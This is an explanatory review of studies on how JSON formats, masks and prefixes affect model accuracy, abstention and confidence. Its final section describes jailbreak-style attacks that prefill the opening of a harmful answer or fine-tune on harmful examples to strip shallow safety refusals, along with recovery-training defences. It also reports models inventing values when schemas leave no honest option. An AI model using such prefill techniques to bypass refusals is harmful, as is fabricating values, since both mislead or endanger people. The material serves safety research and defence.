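To find the source, they held the prompt fixed and switched the mask on and off. Of 72 combinations, 39 showed a significant effect, and 36 of these showed it with the request alone. The mask contributed in 15 and was the only cause in three. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The mask raised the share of valid output from 55.7% to 92.2%, as intended, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free text.

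This is good evidence that a model can lose accuracy without a mask. It is weaker evidence that the mask is harmless, because counting significant results shows how often an effect occurs, not how large it is. The paper's figures for JSON on MATH-500 look quite different from its averages.

| Model | Free text | Points lost, request only | Points lost, request and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | 6.8 | 12.7 |
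| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 9.1 | 15.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 90.5% | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4% | 11.9 | 22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The mask nearly doubled the loss for Qwen3-32B and SmolLM3. Averaged over the six models, it raised the loss from 6.6 to 11.0 points. For maths in JSON, the request was still the larger cause of the loss, but the mask added a substantial 4.4 points.

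Part of the reason may be that models often write formulas with backslash commands such as `\sqrt`. JSON reserves the backslash for its own escape codes, so a mask can block the way a model normally writes a square root. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the results for Qwen3-32B, where the mask added half a point or less to the JSON loss on the science questions and logic puzzles, both of which have single-letter answers.

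### How a request could make a model less accurate

Lee and colleagues attribute the effect to the request changing how much the model writes. In about 110,000 pairs of replies to the same question, the structured reply was shorter 71% of the time, typically by 162 tokens. About a quarter of the answers that were correct in free text became wrong with a format request, and the share passed 40% where the length had changed the most in either direction. The pattern was almost the same with and without the mask.

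The figure of one in four partly reflects chance, because each reply was a single random sample and some correct answers would also have turned wrong on a second free-text attempt. Reply length can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format*, GPT-4o-mini wrote more with the long schema than in free text (852 tokens against 752), but its accuracy still fell by 26 points.

JSON sometimes improved accuracy by preventing a bad habit that a model had in free text. When Nemotron 3 Nano solved logic puzzles in free text, it tended to begin its reply with a Markdown table and fill it in before working through the clues, so early mistakes spread to the rest of the solution. The JSON format made it reason step by step in a text field first, and its accuracy rose by about 8 points. Olmo 3.1 32B also solved the puzzles more accurately in JSON, because a compulsory reasoning field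 prevented the bare guesses that made up 16% of its free-text replies.

The writing tests suggest that format requirements also hurt performance on tasks without a single right answer. Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX and had another model grade the results. Quality fell by 5 to 16 points. Removing the LaTeX commands before grading made little difference, so the grader was not just reacting to the markup.

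Requiring a format barely hurt the accuracy of newer closed models. Without a mask, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 1.2 points better on average with a required format than without one, and Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-5.4-nano both did 2.5 points better. The older gpt-5-nano did 5.2 points worse. Masked JSON didn't hurt the three newer models either, but gpt-5.4-nano did much worse under masks for other formats, often writing placeholder answers. None of the three was its maker's most capable model, so a model doesn't seem to need the largest scale to resist the format tax. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether this resistance came from training on structured output or from something else, because the companies don't publish how they train these models.

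*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for information extraction. It tested GPT-5.4 and two Gemini Flash models with a schema in the prompt, first without enforcing it and then with enforcement. Enforcing it changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The test had only 115 items, and the models got no more than 27% of the values right in any condition, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

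### Matched prompts

An experiment can avoid the unequal prompts Kurt complained about by keeping the prompt and the accepted format the same and changing only the mask. Nguyen and colleagues did this in October 2026 in *Constrained Decoding*, which also contains the no-harm proof. Ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters solved the problems, and an eleventh, Qwen3-32B, extracted answers in some conditions. The tasks included GSM8K, Last Letter and a harder version of Last Letter with eight names. The JSON layout put the reasoning first.

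The mask raised accuracy or left it unchanged in these comparisons. On GSM8K in JSON, it raised Llama 3 8B from 42% to 72% and Qwen3-8B from 57% to 91%. But without the mask, these models often produced JSON that failed the study's strict marking. Qwen3-8B's share of readable replies rose from 63% to almost 100% with the mask, which accounts for most of its gain in accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B, which already produced readable JSON 98% of the time, gained less than one percentage point in accuracy.

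The mask in those runs also enforced a rule about the answer itself, such as requiring a whole number on GSM8K or exactly four letters on Last Letter. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effects of the format and the answer rule separately. On Last Letter, enforcing only the JSON format left Qwen3-8B's accuracy unchanged at 75.6%, and adding the four-letter rule raised it to 79.6%. When Llama reasoned freely before writing JSON, the format mask again changed nothing, and the four-letter rule added 17 points. The rule turned "H E N E" into "hene" and corrected "oya" to "oyaa", which matched the model's own working. So the gains came from prior information about the answer, which an opening brace does not provide.

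Even so, JSON remained less accurate than free text for some models. On Last Letter, with the mask on, Llama scored 2% when it reasoned inside JSON and 71% when it reasoned in ordinary text first. Qwen3-1.7B scored 10% and 65%. It wrote about 73 tokens in JSON and 157 otherwise, so it was probably cutting its reasoning short. Larger and newer models had much smaller gaps, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better in JSON.

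Kurt had got 77% from Llama 3 8B on the same task, also with masked JSON and the reasoning first. The most visible difference is that Kurt's prompt included a complete worked example in JSON, while Nguyen and colleagues' prompt did not. Both experiments used JSON and a mask, yet their results differed by 75 points, which suggests that neither JSON nor masking determines much of the accuracy by itself.

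Lee and colleagues agree with Nguyen and colleagues that models, especially small open ones, can do worse when they reason inside a required format, and that most of this loss appears even without a mask. They seem to disagree about the mask's effect, since it slightly lowered accuracy in one study and raised it in the other. Much of this difference comes from how the studies scored answers. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer in broken JSON, so repairing the JSON could not raise a model's score. Nguyen and colleagues gave no credit for such answers, so repairing the JSON could raise the score a great deal.

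### Results that blame the mask

Two other studies had different results. Reddy and colleagues tested six models on MATH-500 with a plain prompt, with a prompt describing the JSON schema, and with that schema prompt plus a mask. The schema prompt alone lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, scored 71.4% with the plain prompt, 71.2% with the schema prompt and 43.6% with the mask added.

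*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for one of its three models. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. The mask lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate), and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. An early run put Qwen's accuracy at only 27% because a set-up error cut off the model's thinking.

These losses are too big to dismiss, and they show that the effect of a mask varies a lot between models. Reddy and colleagues blame distorted probabilities, but the results of their own remedy give some reason to doubt this. The remedy lets the model solve the problem in free text before any mask applies, yet the 14-billion-parameter model still scored only 58.6% on MATH-500, compared with 76.0% on a plain prompt. If the model had already worked out the answer without restrictions, the 17-point loss must have arisen when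 it copied the answer into JSON or when the software marked it. Lee and colleagues ran a comparable conversion on MATH-500 with a mask and a lenient judge, and Qwen3-32B lost no accuracy. Marking that is easily thrown off by mathematical notation could therefore explain much of the difference between the two studies, though nobody has checked this by marking one study's outputs with the other's method.

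### Answering first and formatting afterwards

If reasoning inside the format lowers accuracy, one remedy is to have the model reason before it formats the answer. In two-pass generation, the model first answers a prompt that doesn't mention a format, and a second call converts the answer to JSON. Tam and colleagues found that this was nearly as accurate as free text, though conversion errors slightly lowered Llama's accuracy.

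Lee and colleagues tested a two-pass method, in which the model answers in free text and a second call puts the answer into the required format, on 72 combinations of open model, task and format. Compared with answering directly in the format, it significantly improved scores in 42 combinations and worsened them in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Several models also beat their own free-text scores, so the second call must sometimes have changed or completed the answer rather than just copying it.

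The failures were rare but severe. On the logic puzzles, Qwen3-8B scored 36 points below its free-text result when the second call described the LaTeX format without giving examples, and 4.5 points above it when the call included examples. Two passes also roughly double the number of tokens, and they don't always beat direct JSON. In Nguyen and colleagues' Last Letter test, with masks in both conditions, Qwen3-8B scored 73.5% with two passes and 79.6% when it reasoned inside the JSON.

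Reddy and colleagues' remedy, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, is a version of this. The model first writes an unrestricted draft, then generates the final JSON under a mask with the draft in its context. The draft should make the required braces and field names more probable, so the mask distorts less. Across six models and four datasets, average accuracy rose from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5%. The two smallest models gained the most on GSM8K, going from 15% to 39% and from 49% to 74%, while the largest went from 86% to 95%.

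Converting a draft takes less ability than writing one. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model writing the draft and a 1.5-billion-parameter model converting it reached about 91%, more than a masked 14-billion-parameter model alone. Sampling 13 drafts and taking a majority vote before converting one raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 78% to 83%. Voting over 13 masked answers raised the accuracy of ordinary masking from 64% to 73%, which is still below the 78% from a single draft.

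Models that can think before their visible reply don't need a second call. In Lee and colleagues' tests, switching on thinking improved 43 of the 72 combinations, by 9.2 points on average, and worsened 11, mostly on the logic puzzles. It never made maths results significantly worse. Although the format request was still in the prompt, no more than 3% of the sentences in the models' thinking mentioned the format. This is also evidence against the idea that merely reading a request for JSON disrupts the reasoning. The harm seems to come when the model has to reason and format at the same time in its visible answer. Thinking did not prevent the harm on writing tasks, though, where the text being formatted is itself the product.

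A more efficient option is to let the model reason in free text and apply the mask only at the end of the same reply. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen and colleagues let the model write anything until it produces a trigger token, after which the mask allows only the required JSON. This adds between 5 and 20 tokens and needs no second call.

The choice of trigger affected accuracy. Models use an opening brace to start JSON, but also in the middle of mathematical working. With `{` among the triggers, the mask sometimes took effect before the model had finished, and accuracy on GSM8K was more than 30% worse than with a safer method. The safer method starts the JSON only after the model generates its end-of-sequence token, which signals that it has finished.

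With the safer trigger, Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% on GSM8K and 70.3% on Last Letter, compared with 66.2% and 41.9% for free text. The gains came from recovering answers that the model had already reached, not from better reasoning. The working was identical in both conditions, but the free-text score counted only answers that followed a set phrase such as "answer is:".

In the trigger experiment, the same brace reduced accuracy far less when it came after the model's working than in the middle of it, so the position of a format prefix is likely to matter. At the very start of a reply, the brace's effect should depend on whether the JSON object has a field for reasoning and whether the model makes full use of that field.

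### Tests of an opening by itself

All of the JSON results above come from requests, masks or tool calls. Verma came close with a prompt stating that the response must begin with `{`, but this is still only an instruction. No published experiment appears to have measured accuracy after inserting the opening of a JSON object, with the prompt unchanged and no mask.

The closest tests to a partial JSON opening used prose openings. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* inserted a short opening before the answer and read the model's choice from the next token. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 63.1% to 68.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 71% to 85% on a set of elementary science questions. Qwen2 7B's accuracy hardly changed on MMLU and fell by about two points on one other test. Some of the gains must come from replies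 that would otherwise have started with a phrase instead of an option letter, so the gains don't show that the opening made the models know more.

Nguyen and colleagues' October study includes another experiment that comes close to testing a format prefix. They used a mask to force replies to begin with "Let's think step by step", which has the same effect as inserting those words. On GSM8K, two small models gained about two points and the rest changed by less than one. On the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, three models gained between one and two and a half points, while Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 62.2% to 55.6%. That drop is about two of the exam's 30 questions, and scores varied by several points from run to run. The GSM8K prompts already told the models to think step by step, which may be why the forced words added little on that test.

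The published results still support some predictions about a brace. If the prompt already asks for JSON and the model would have written it anyway, the brace should mainly remove code fences and introductions, and any accuracy lost to reasoning inside JSON would remain. A brace is riskier when the prompt doesn't ask for JSON. Lee and colleagues left out the condition that combined a mask with a prompt that didn't mention the format, because it produced incoherent output. A lone brace constrains the model less than a mask does, since the model can write anything after it, but the model would have to guess what the object should contain.

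## Experiments on errors and uncertainty inside valid JSON

A program that receives broken JSON can reject it and query the model again, but valid JSON containing a wrong value causes no parsing error. If a model gives the SmartHome Mini's price as 94.99 instead of 49.99, the program stores the wrong price.

Errors like this are common even in strong models. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right. The marking was strict (a model got no credit for writing "United States" where the answer key had "American"), so probably fewer than 20% of the values would mislead a user.

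A reply can also contain the right reasoning and still give the program the wrong answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, using a long prompt that encouraged it to make its point first. One reply first recommended walking, then correctly explained that the car had to be there. That reply was prose, but if a JSON reply put the same recommendation in an `answer` field and the reasoning in a later `explanation` field, a program that reads only `answer` would get the wrong recommendation.

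### Small models under a mask

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured how often small models put wrong answers in valid JSON. The main experiment tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 computer-generated problems in arithmetic, logic and similar areas. In one condition the prompt only requested JSON, while in another a mask restricted the output to a JSON object containing an answer.

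| Reply | Request only | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the schema, right answer | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Fits the schema, wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Does not fit the schema | 38.5% | almost 0% |

The mask removed nearly all the failures that a program could detect, and wrong answers in valid JSON rose by about the same amount. Accuracy, counting right answers even in broken JSON, fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

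The arithmetic problems suggest one reason. When the schema was only requested, the models solved 32.2% of them, compared with 5.3% when the mask enforced it. Without the mask, a third of the replies fitted the schema, and just 3.3% of all replies were both right and valid. The models were therefore right in about 10% of the replies that fitted the schema and 43% of those that didn't. The replies that broke the schema may have included some working, which the mask ruled out.

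SmolLM2 1.7B became more accurate with the mask, but in a separate run, the accuracy of the larger Qwen2.5 3B fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

In another test, Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry fitted the schema with or without the mask, but the share with correct details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when Ray switched the mask on. Of the 104 faulty entries produced with the mask, 102 had only the meeting length wrong. In one of them, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

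The calendar result is hard to explain by Ray's argument that small models have too little capacity to solve a problem and format the answer at the same time. A mask only removes tokens, so if all the entries generated without the mask already fitted the schema, a mask that enforced only that schema would have had almost nothing to remove. Either this mask was stricter than the schema, for example about field order or spacing, or the two runs differed in some other way.

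Lee and colleagues found a more extreme failure in gpt-5.4-nano, a commercial model that did well in masked JSON. It scored 88.9% on MATH-500 in free text. An XML mask lowered this score by 59 points and a LaTeX mask by 29, while requesting those formats without a mask lowered it by less than three. The layouts left room for reasoning, but the model's replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. Software that checks only whether the answer field contains text would accept these placeholders.

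The grammar alone can't explain this collapse, because the older gpt-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and mask, while gpt-5.4-nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues think the newer model's training in structured output focused on JSON and didn't carry over to other grammars.

An opening brace could make failures harder to notice if it turned rambling wrong answers into tidy JSON, though it would not force any of these errors.

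### When the price is missing

If the SmartHome Mini advertisement doesn't mention a price, a model answering in free text can write that the price is missing, but in JSON its options depend on the schema.

| Schema for the price | What the model can write | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| A required number | Any number, such as 0 or 49.99 | Nothing, because an invented price looks like a real one |
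| A number or null | A number or `null` | That there is no price, but not why |
| A number or null, plus a required status | `null` with a status such as "not stated" or "unreadable" | Why there is no price, if the status is right |

The status field should probably come before the price, so that the model generates whether there is a price before it writes one. The two fields can still contradict each other, so the program should reject an object that gives a price but marks it as not stated.

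*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses a similar layout for question answering, starting with a decision to answer or abstain, followed by the answer, a confidence score and brief reasoning. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset drawn from articles about a metal-coating process, has a yes-or-no field for each of several optional steps, alongside fields for the step's settings. This helps in interpreting omitted fields, which could otherwise mean either that the article didn't report a setting or that the model missed it.

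Benchmarks differ in how they score a missing value. *ExtractBench* (2026), published in February, distinguishes a null from an omitted field and counts any value as a hallucination if the correct entry is null. A different benchmark also named *ExtractBench* (2026), published in July, treats an omitted field as a null and gives credit for either when the document has no value. The lack of an agreed convention also makes abstentions harder to count. To find them in extracted sustainability data, *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026) searches for empty replies, several spellings of "N/A", whole JSON objects filled with "N/A", and 20 patterns of refusal wording.

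Some prompts tell the model to supply a value that may be false. When models can't extract a required field, *SO-Bench* (2025) instructs them to use the schema's default, if there is one, or the first value in a fixed list. If a schema had no default and listed black first, the model would have to record a product of unknown colour as black.

### Inventing what the source leaves out

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how models respond when the information they need is missing. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting to social media posts. They saw the number of likes and replies but none of the replies' text, so any specific description was invented. The models answered in free text, in JSON that allowed a value meaning "insufficient evidence" (or null), and in JSON whose required fields allowed no such value. The table gives the share of answers with an invented reaction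 for six of the models.

| Model | Free text | JSON with an "unknown" value | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction in free text but always did when the schema left no alternative. It ran at high reasoning effort, so thinking first didn't prevent this. Haiku scored 0% in the last column because in all 40 trials it refused to fill in the form and explained why in prose, which a program expecting JSON would treat as an error.

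The last column mostly measures whether a model will break the format. The schema allowed no truthful value for the sentiment field, so any model that filled it in with an allowed value had to invent something. Most of the open models also invented reactions in free text, so GPT-5.5 is the clearest evidence that the format itself can cause the problem.

The middle column is more informative about whether a better schema would help. GPT-5.5 and Opus usually took the option of not answering, but all nine open models still invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials. Usman then ran five open models under a mask that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null. In 200 trials, they never used either for the sentiment, the themes of the replies or a representative quotation. Two of the models used "insufficient evidence" for the level of controversy, 12 times in total, so those two could produce it.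 A nullable price field would therefore help prevent invented prices with some models but do little with others.

A second test used support tickets for untranscribed phone calls. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list and invented one in all 20 trials. It never invented a customer quotation, because that field accepted any text and the model could write that no quote was available. Similarly, a price field that accepts text might contain "not stated" where a numeric field would contain a made-up number. Opus ignored the required schema and returned a JSON object with the status `insufficient_data` and a reason, which a developer could write code to detect.

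Prompt instructions may not fix a bad schema. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment, but when the schema required a value, the instruction made no difference for four of them. Each model had only ten trials.

Adding an "unknown" option can also make models abstain too often. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added "Unknown" as a third choice to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Using an unrelated word such as "Triangular" as the third choice had nearly the same effect. Adding "Unknown" to questions with four options changed little.

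When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain again, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on. Guessing would have given 50%, and a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 67%. Many of the abstentions may therefore have been reasonable, although the team takes the result as evidence that the models could have answered. The experiment offered the choices in the prompt and didn't test a schema.

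### Fields for confidence

A schema can also include a field for the model's confidence in a value. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a confidence field useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which answers to check. To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

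*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with the probabilities they gave to the labels. The models sorted texts into categories, and the figures are averages over nine open models and five datasets.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage in JSON, before the label | 0.217 | 0.618 |
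| Percentage in JSON, after the label | 0.212 | 0.658 |
| Five-step verbal scale in JSON, after the label | 0.150 | 0.636 |
| Label probabilities, plain text | 0.223 | 0.763 |
| Label probabilities after a JSON prefix | 0.222 | 0.762 |

The verbal scale, which ran from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", was the best calibrated, but label probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Stated percentages did slightly better when they came after the label, with the model's answer already in its input.

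The last row is a rare test of a real JSON prefix. The experimenters supplied an opening such as `{"label": "`, split into the same tokens each model used in its own JSON, and then read the probabilities of the permitted labels. Calibration and AUROC hardly changed from plain text, and accuracy was 71.5% instead of 72.3%. The experimenters scored only the permitted labels, so the test can't show whether the model would have written something else.

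Neither stated confidence nor token probabilities can reveal an error already in the model's input. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) gives the example of text that scanning software has misread. A model that copies the misread text faithfully can give it a high probability. On fields extracted from business documents, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.692, and token probabilities did about as well.

Outside checks can supply some of the missing information. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) searches the page for each extracted value and adjusts the field's stated confidence based on the result. If the model invented a price for the SmartHome Mini, the search would find no match, which is a strong sign of an error. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) instead uses a second model call to generate reasons each value might be wrong before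 scoring it.

### Reading an answer from the first token

Researchers can also get a model's answer and confidence on a multiple-choice question without generating a full reply. They take the model's probabilities for the first token, keep only those for the option letters and rescale them to add up to one. The letter with the highest probability counts as the answer.

The rescaling can hide the fact that the model was unlikely to begin its answer with an option letter. If a model gives 90% probability to "The", 6% to "B", 2% to "A" and the rest to other words, the rescaled result is B with 75% confidence. The survey simulation in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) requests the 20 most probable tokens and estimates the probability of any option missing from them. If it has no usable probability for any option, it records all the options as equally likely.

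Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token answers with what the models wrote. For the smallest model, Llama 2 7B, the two differed on as many as 66.2% of opinion survey questions, partly because the model often declined to give an opinion. For Llama 2 70B, the figure was 13.3%. Instructing models to begin with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models tested, but didn't eliminate it.

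An example in the prompt could bias the first-token method toward the example's answer. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the method chose C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter.

A prefix can prevent the unwanted first words. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". With this prefix, Llama 3.1 8B's most probable next token on MMLU was a valid option letter 99.3% of the time, up from 9.5% without it. For Phi-4 14B, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%.

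The letters also seemed more likely to be real answers. For Llama, the number of different tokens following a valid letter fell from roughly 42 to 5, which suggests fewer replies like "A possible answer could be C".

This still doesn't show that the prefix removed the mismatch Wang and colleagues had found, because the later experiment compared the overall accuracy of first-token and written answers, not whether the two answers to each question matched. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B's first-token and written answers differed 51.4% of the time, but their accuracy differed by only six points (34.9% and 41.0%, respectively).

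### Agreement and calibration

A first-token answer can match the written answer every time and still have badly calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model gives A 60% and B 40%. If a developer squares both numbers and rescales them to add up to 100%, A gets 69% and B gets 31%. This changes the confidence but leaves A as the chosen letter, so agreement with the written answer stays the same.

The prose prefix improved the validity of the first token and most measures of calibration. One measure of calibration error fell in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. For Llama on MMLU, it fell from 0.206 to 0.129. The Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes, got slightly worse in two of the 16 combinations.

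A prompt change can also improve a model's accuracy while worsening its calibration. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared multiple-choice prompts ending in "Answer:" with prompts that add a space after the colon. Leaving out the space avoids the token-boundary problem that affects prefixes ending in a space. Without the space, measured accuracy on MMLU rose for all 15 models and calibration improved for most of them. However, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's calibration error rose from 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points while its accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

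Researchers also disagree about whether token probabilities should match confidence. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that the two serve different purposes. If a model has good reason to be 70% confident in an answer, it will be right most often by giving that answer every time, not 70% of the time. The probability of writing the answer should then be close to 100%, while a separate confidence field should contain 70%.

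When an answer is longer than one token, the first token's probability can also overstate the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) gives the example of "red car" and "red bus", which begin with the same token. In the product example, a high probability for "black" as the first token of a colour field could cover both "black" and "black and white".

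## Experiments on refusals when the opening is already written

A refusal declines a request as harmful or improper, whereas an abstention is a reply in which the model declines because it lacks the answer. Most refusals begin with the same few words, which makes them easy to disturb by changing the start of the reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) counted these openings in replies to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 1.1 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

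Refusals from later models also tend to start with the same few words. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) report that 87 of Qwen2.5 7B's 91 refusals on one benchmark started with "I'm sorry, but I". In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The token "I" opened 99.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals but only 1.7% of its other replies.

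A prefix replaces the opening words of a refusal. After an opening brace, the reply can no longer start with "I". The model can still refuse inside the JSON object, or break the JSON and refuse in prose, but it may have had little training in either.

The stock openings don't cover every refusal, though. Howard and colleagues compiled lists of refusal openings for seven models, one list per model, and tested them on new prompts. The lists missed 2.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals and 20.3% of Qwen2.5 7B's. Most of the missed replies began by deflecting the request, pushing back or declining in less common words.

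### Shallow safety alignment

Developers use safety alignment to train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues call this alignment shallow when it changes the model's probabilities mainly for the first few output tokens.

The first piece of evidence comes from base models, which have had no safety training. Given the HEx-PHI instructions, the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B produced harmful replies 68.6% and 85.4% of the time, respectively. Starting the replies with one of five short refusal openings reduced these rates to between 2% and 16% for Llama and between 1% and 14% for Gemma, depending on the opening. In ordinary text, people who say they cannot do something seldom go on to do it, so a model that has only learned to continue text will usually continue a refusal too.

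Safety training can take a shortcut by making a refusal opening very likely without changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow. By the chain rule, if training reduces the probability of a harmful reply's first token to zero, the whole reply has a probability of zero, however likely the remaining tokens would be after it. Anyone who supplies that first token removes this protection.

Qi and colleagues tested whether real chat models had learned the shortcut by comparing the next-token distributions of chat and base versions at each position in the same harmful answers. The distributions differed far more at the first few tokens than later. When the team supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part grew longer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found the same trend on 100 harmful requests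 from another benchmark. These openings supplied harmful content as well as a different first word, so they gave the models much more than a format prefix does.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training mainly changes how replies begin. People who write example replies don't write ones that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded only for replies it generates itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

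Lyu, Cai and colleagues (*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, 2026) add a reason based on how training adjusts the model. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, a training step raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Even a base model predicts the rest of a typical refusal fairly well after "I cannot", so the later tokens contribute little and the opening gets most of the adjustment. Lyu and colleagues prove this for the case where the model is almost certain of every later token. In the two base Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token levelled off at around 0.5, so the real effect should be weaker than the one in the proof.

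Further training can quickly undo a shallow change. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most. A penalty for changing those probabilities, strongest over the first five tokens, held the rate to 4.6% after a full run, compared with 88.9% without it. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) develops this idea by restricting changes to safety-related tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, its method kept harmful replies below 3% on three benchmarks, while adding safe examples to the training data left them between 16% and 85%.

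### Training models to recover

Qi and colleagues also proposed a remedy based on safety recovery examples, which models don't normally see in training. Each consists of a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour. Half the time, the harmful beginning was left out; otherwise it was 1 to 100 tokens long.

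This worked well on openings of the length used in training. When the model was given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Later studies found that the protection works but weakens as the harmful opening gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemma 2 9B model with this kind of training on much longer openings. After 500 tokens, it refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the model without it refused about 1% or fewer. The training did not make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous (12.8%, against 14.0% before). Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues consider a strong example of deeper alignment, refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens.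 They counted a refusal only if certain keywords appeared within the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed refusals that came later or used other words.

Recovery training also carries over poorly to harmful text that appears elsewhere in the reply. Lyu and colleagues retrained Llama 2 7B Chat using Qi and colleagues' method. When harmful text stood at the start of the reply, between 4% and 21% of replies were harmful, depending on the length of that text. When it came later, after the beginning of a refusal, between 18% and 34% were harmful. With ordinary refusal training, the rate was 75% or more in both cases. Training on harmful text at varying positions lowered the rate to between 3% and 6% when the text came later, and did about as well as Qi and colleagues' method when it came at the start.

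The training objective may also matter. A common method, direct preference optimization, trains the model to widen the gap between the probabilities of a preferred and a rejected reply. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, point out that the method almost stops raising the probability of the refusal once that gap is wide enough, even if the refusal is still not very likely. They instead train directly on recovery examples and use a separate term to make harmful answers less likely.

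Some defences give the model another chance to refuse partway through a reply. Zhang and colleagues do this by reinserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In training, that marker came just before the model's refusals, and repeating it often makes the model break off a harmful answer and refuse. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even 500 tokens into a reply.

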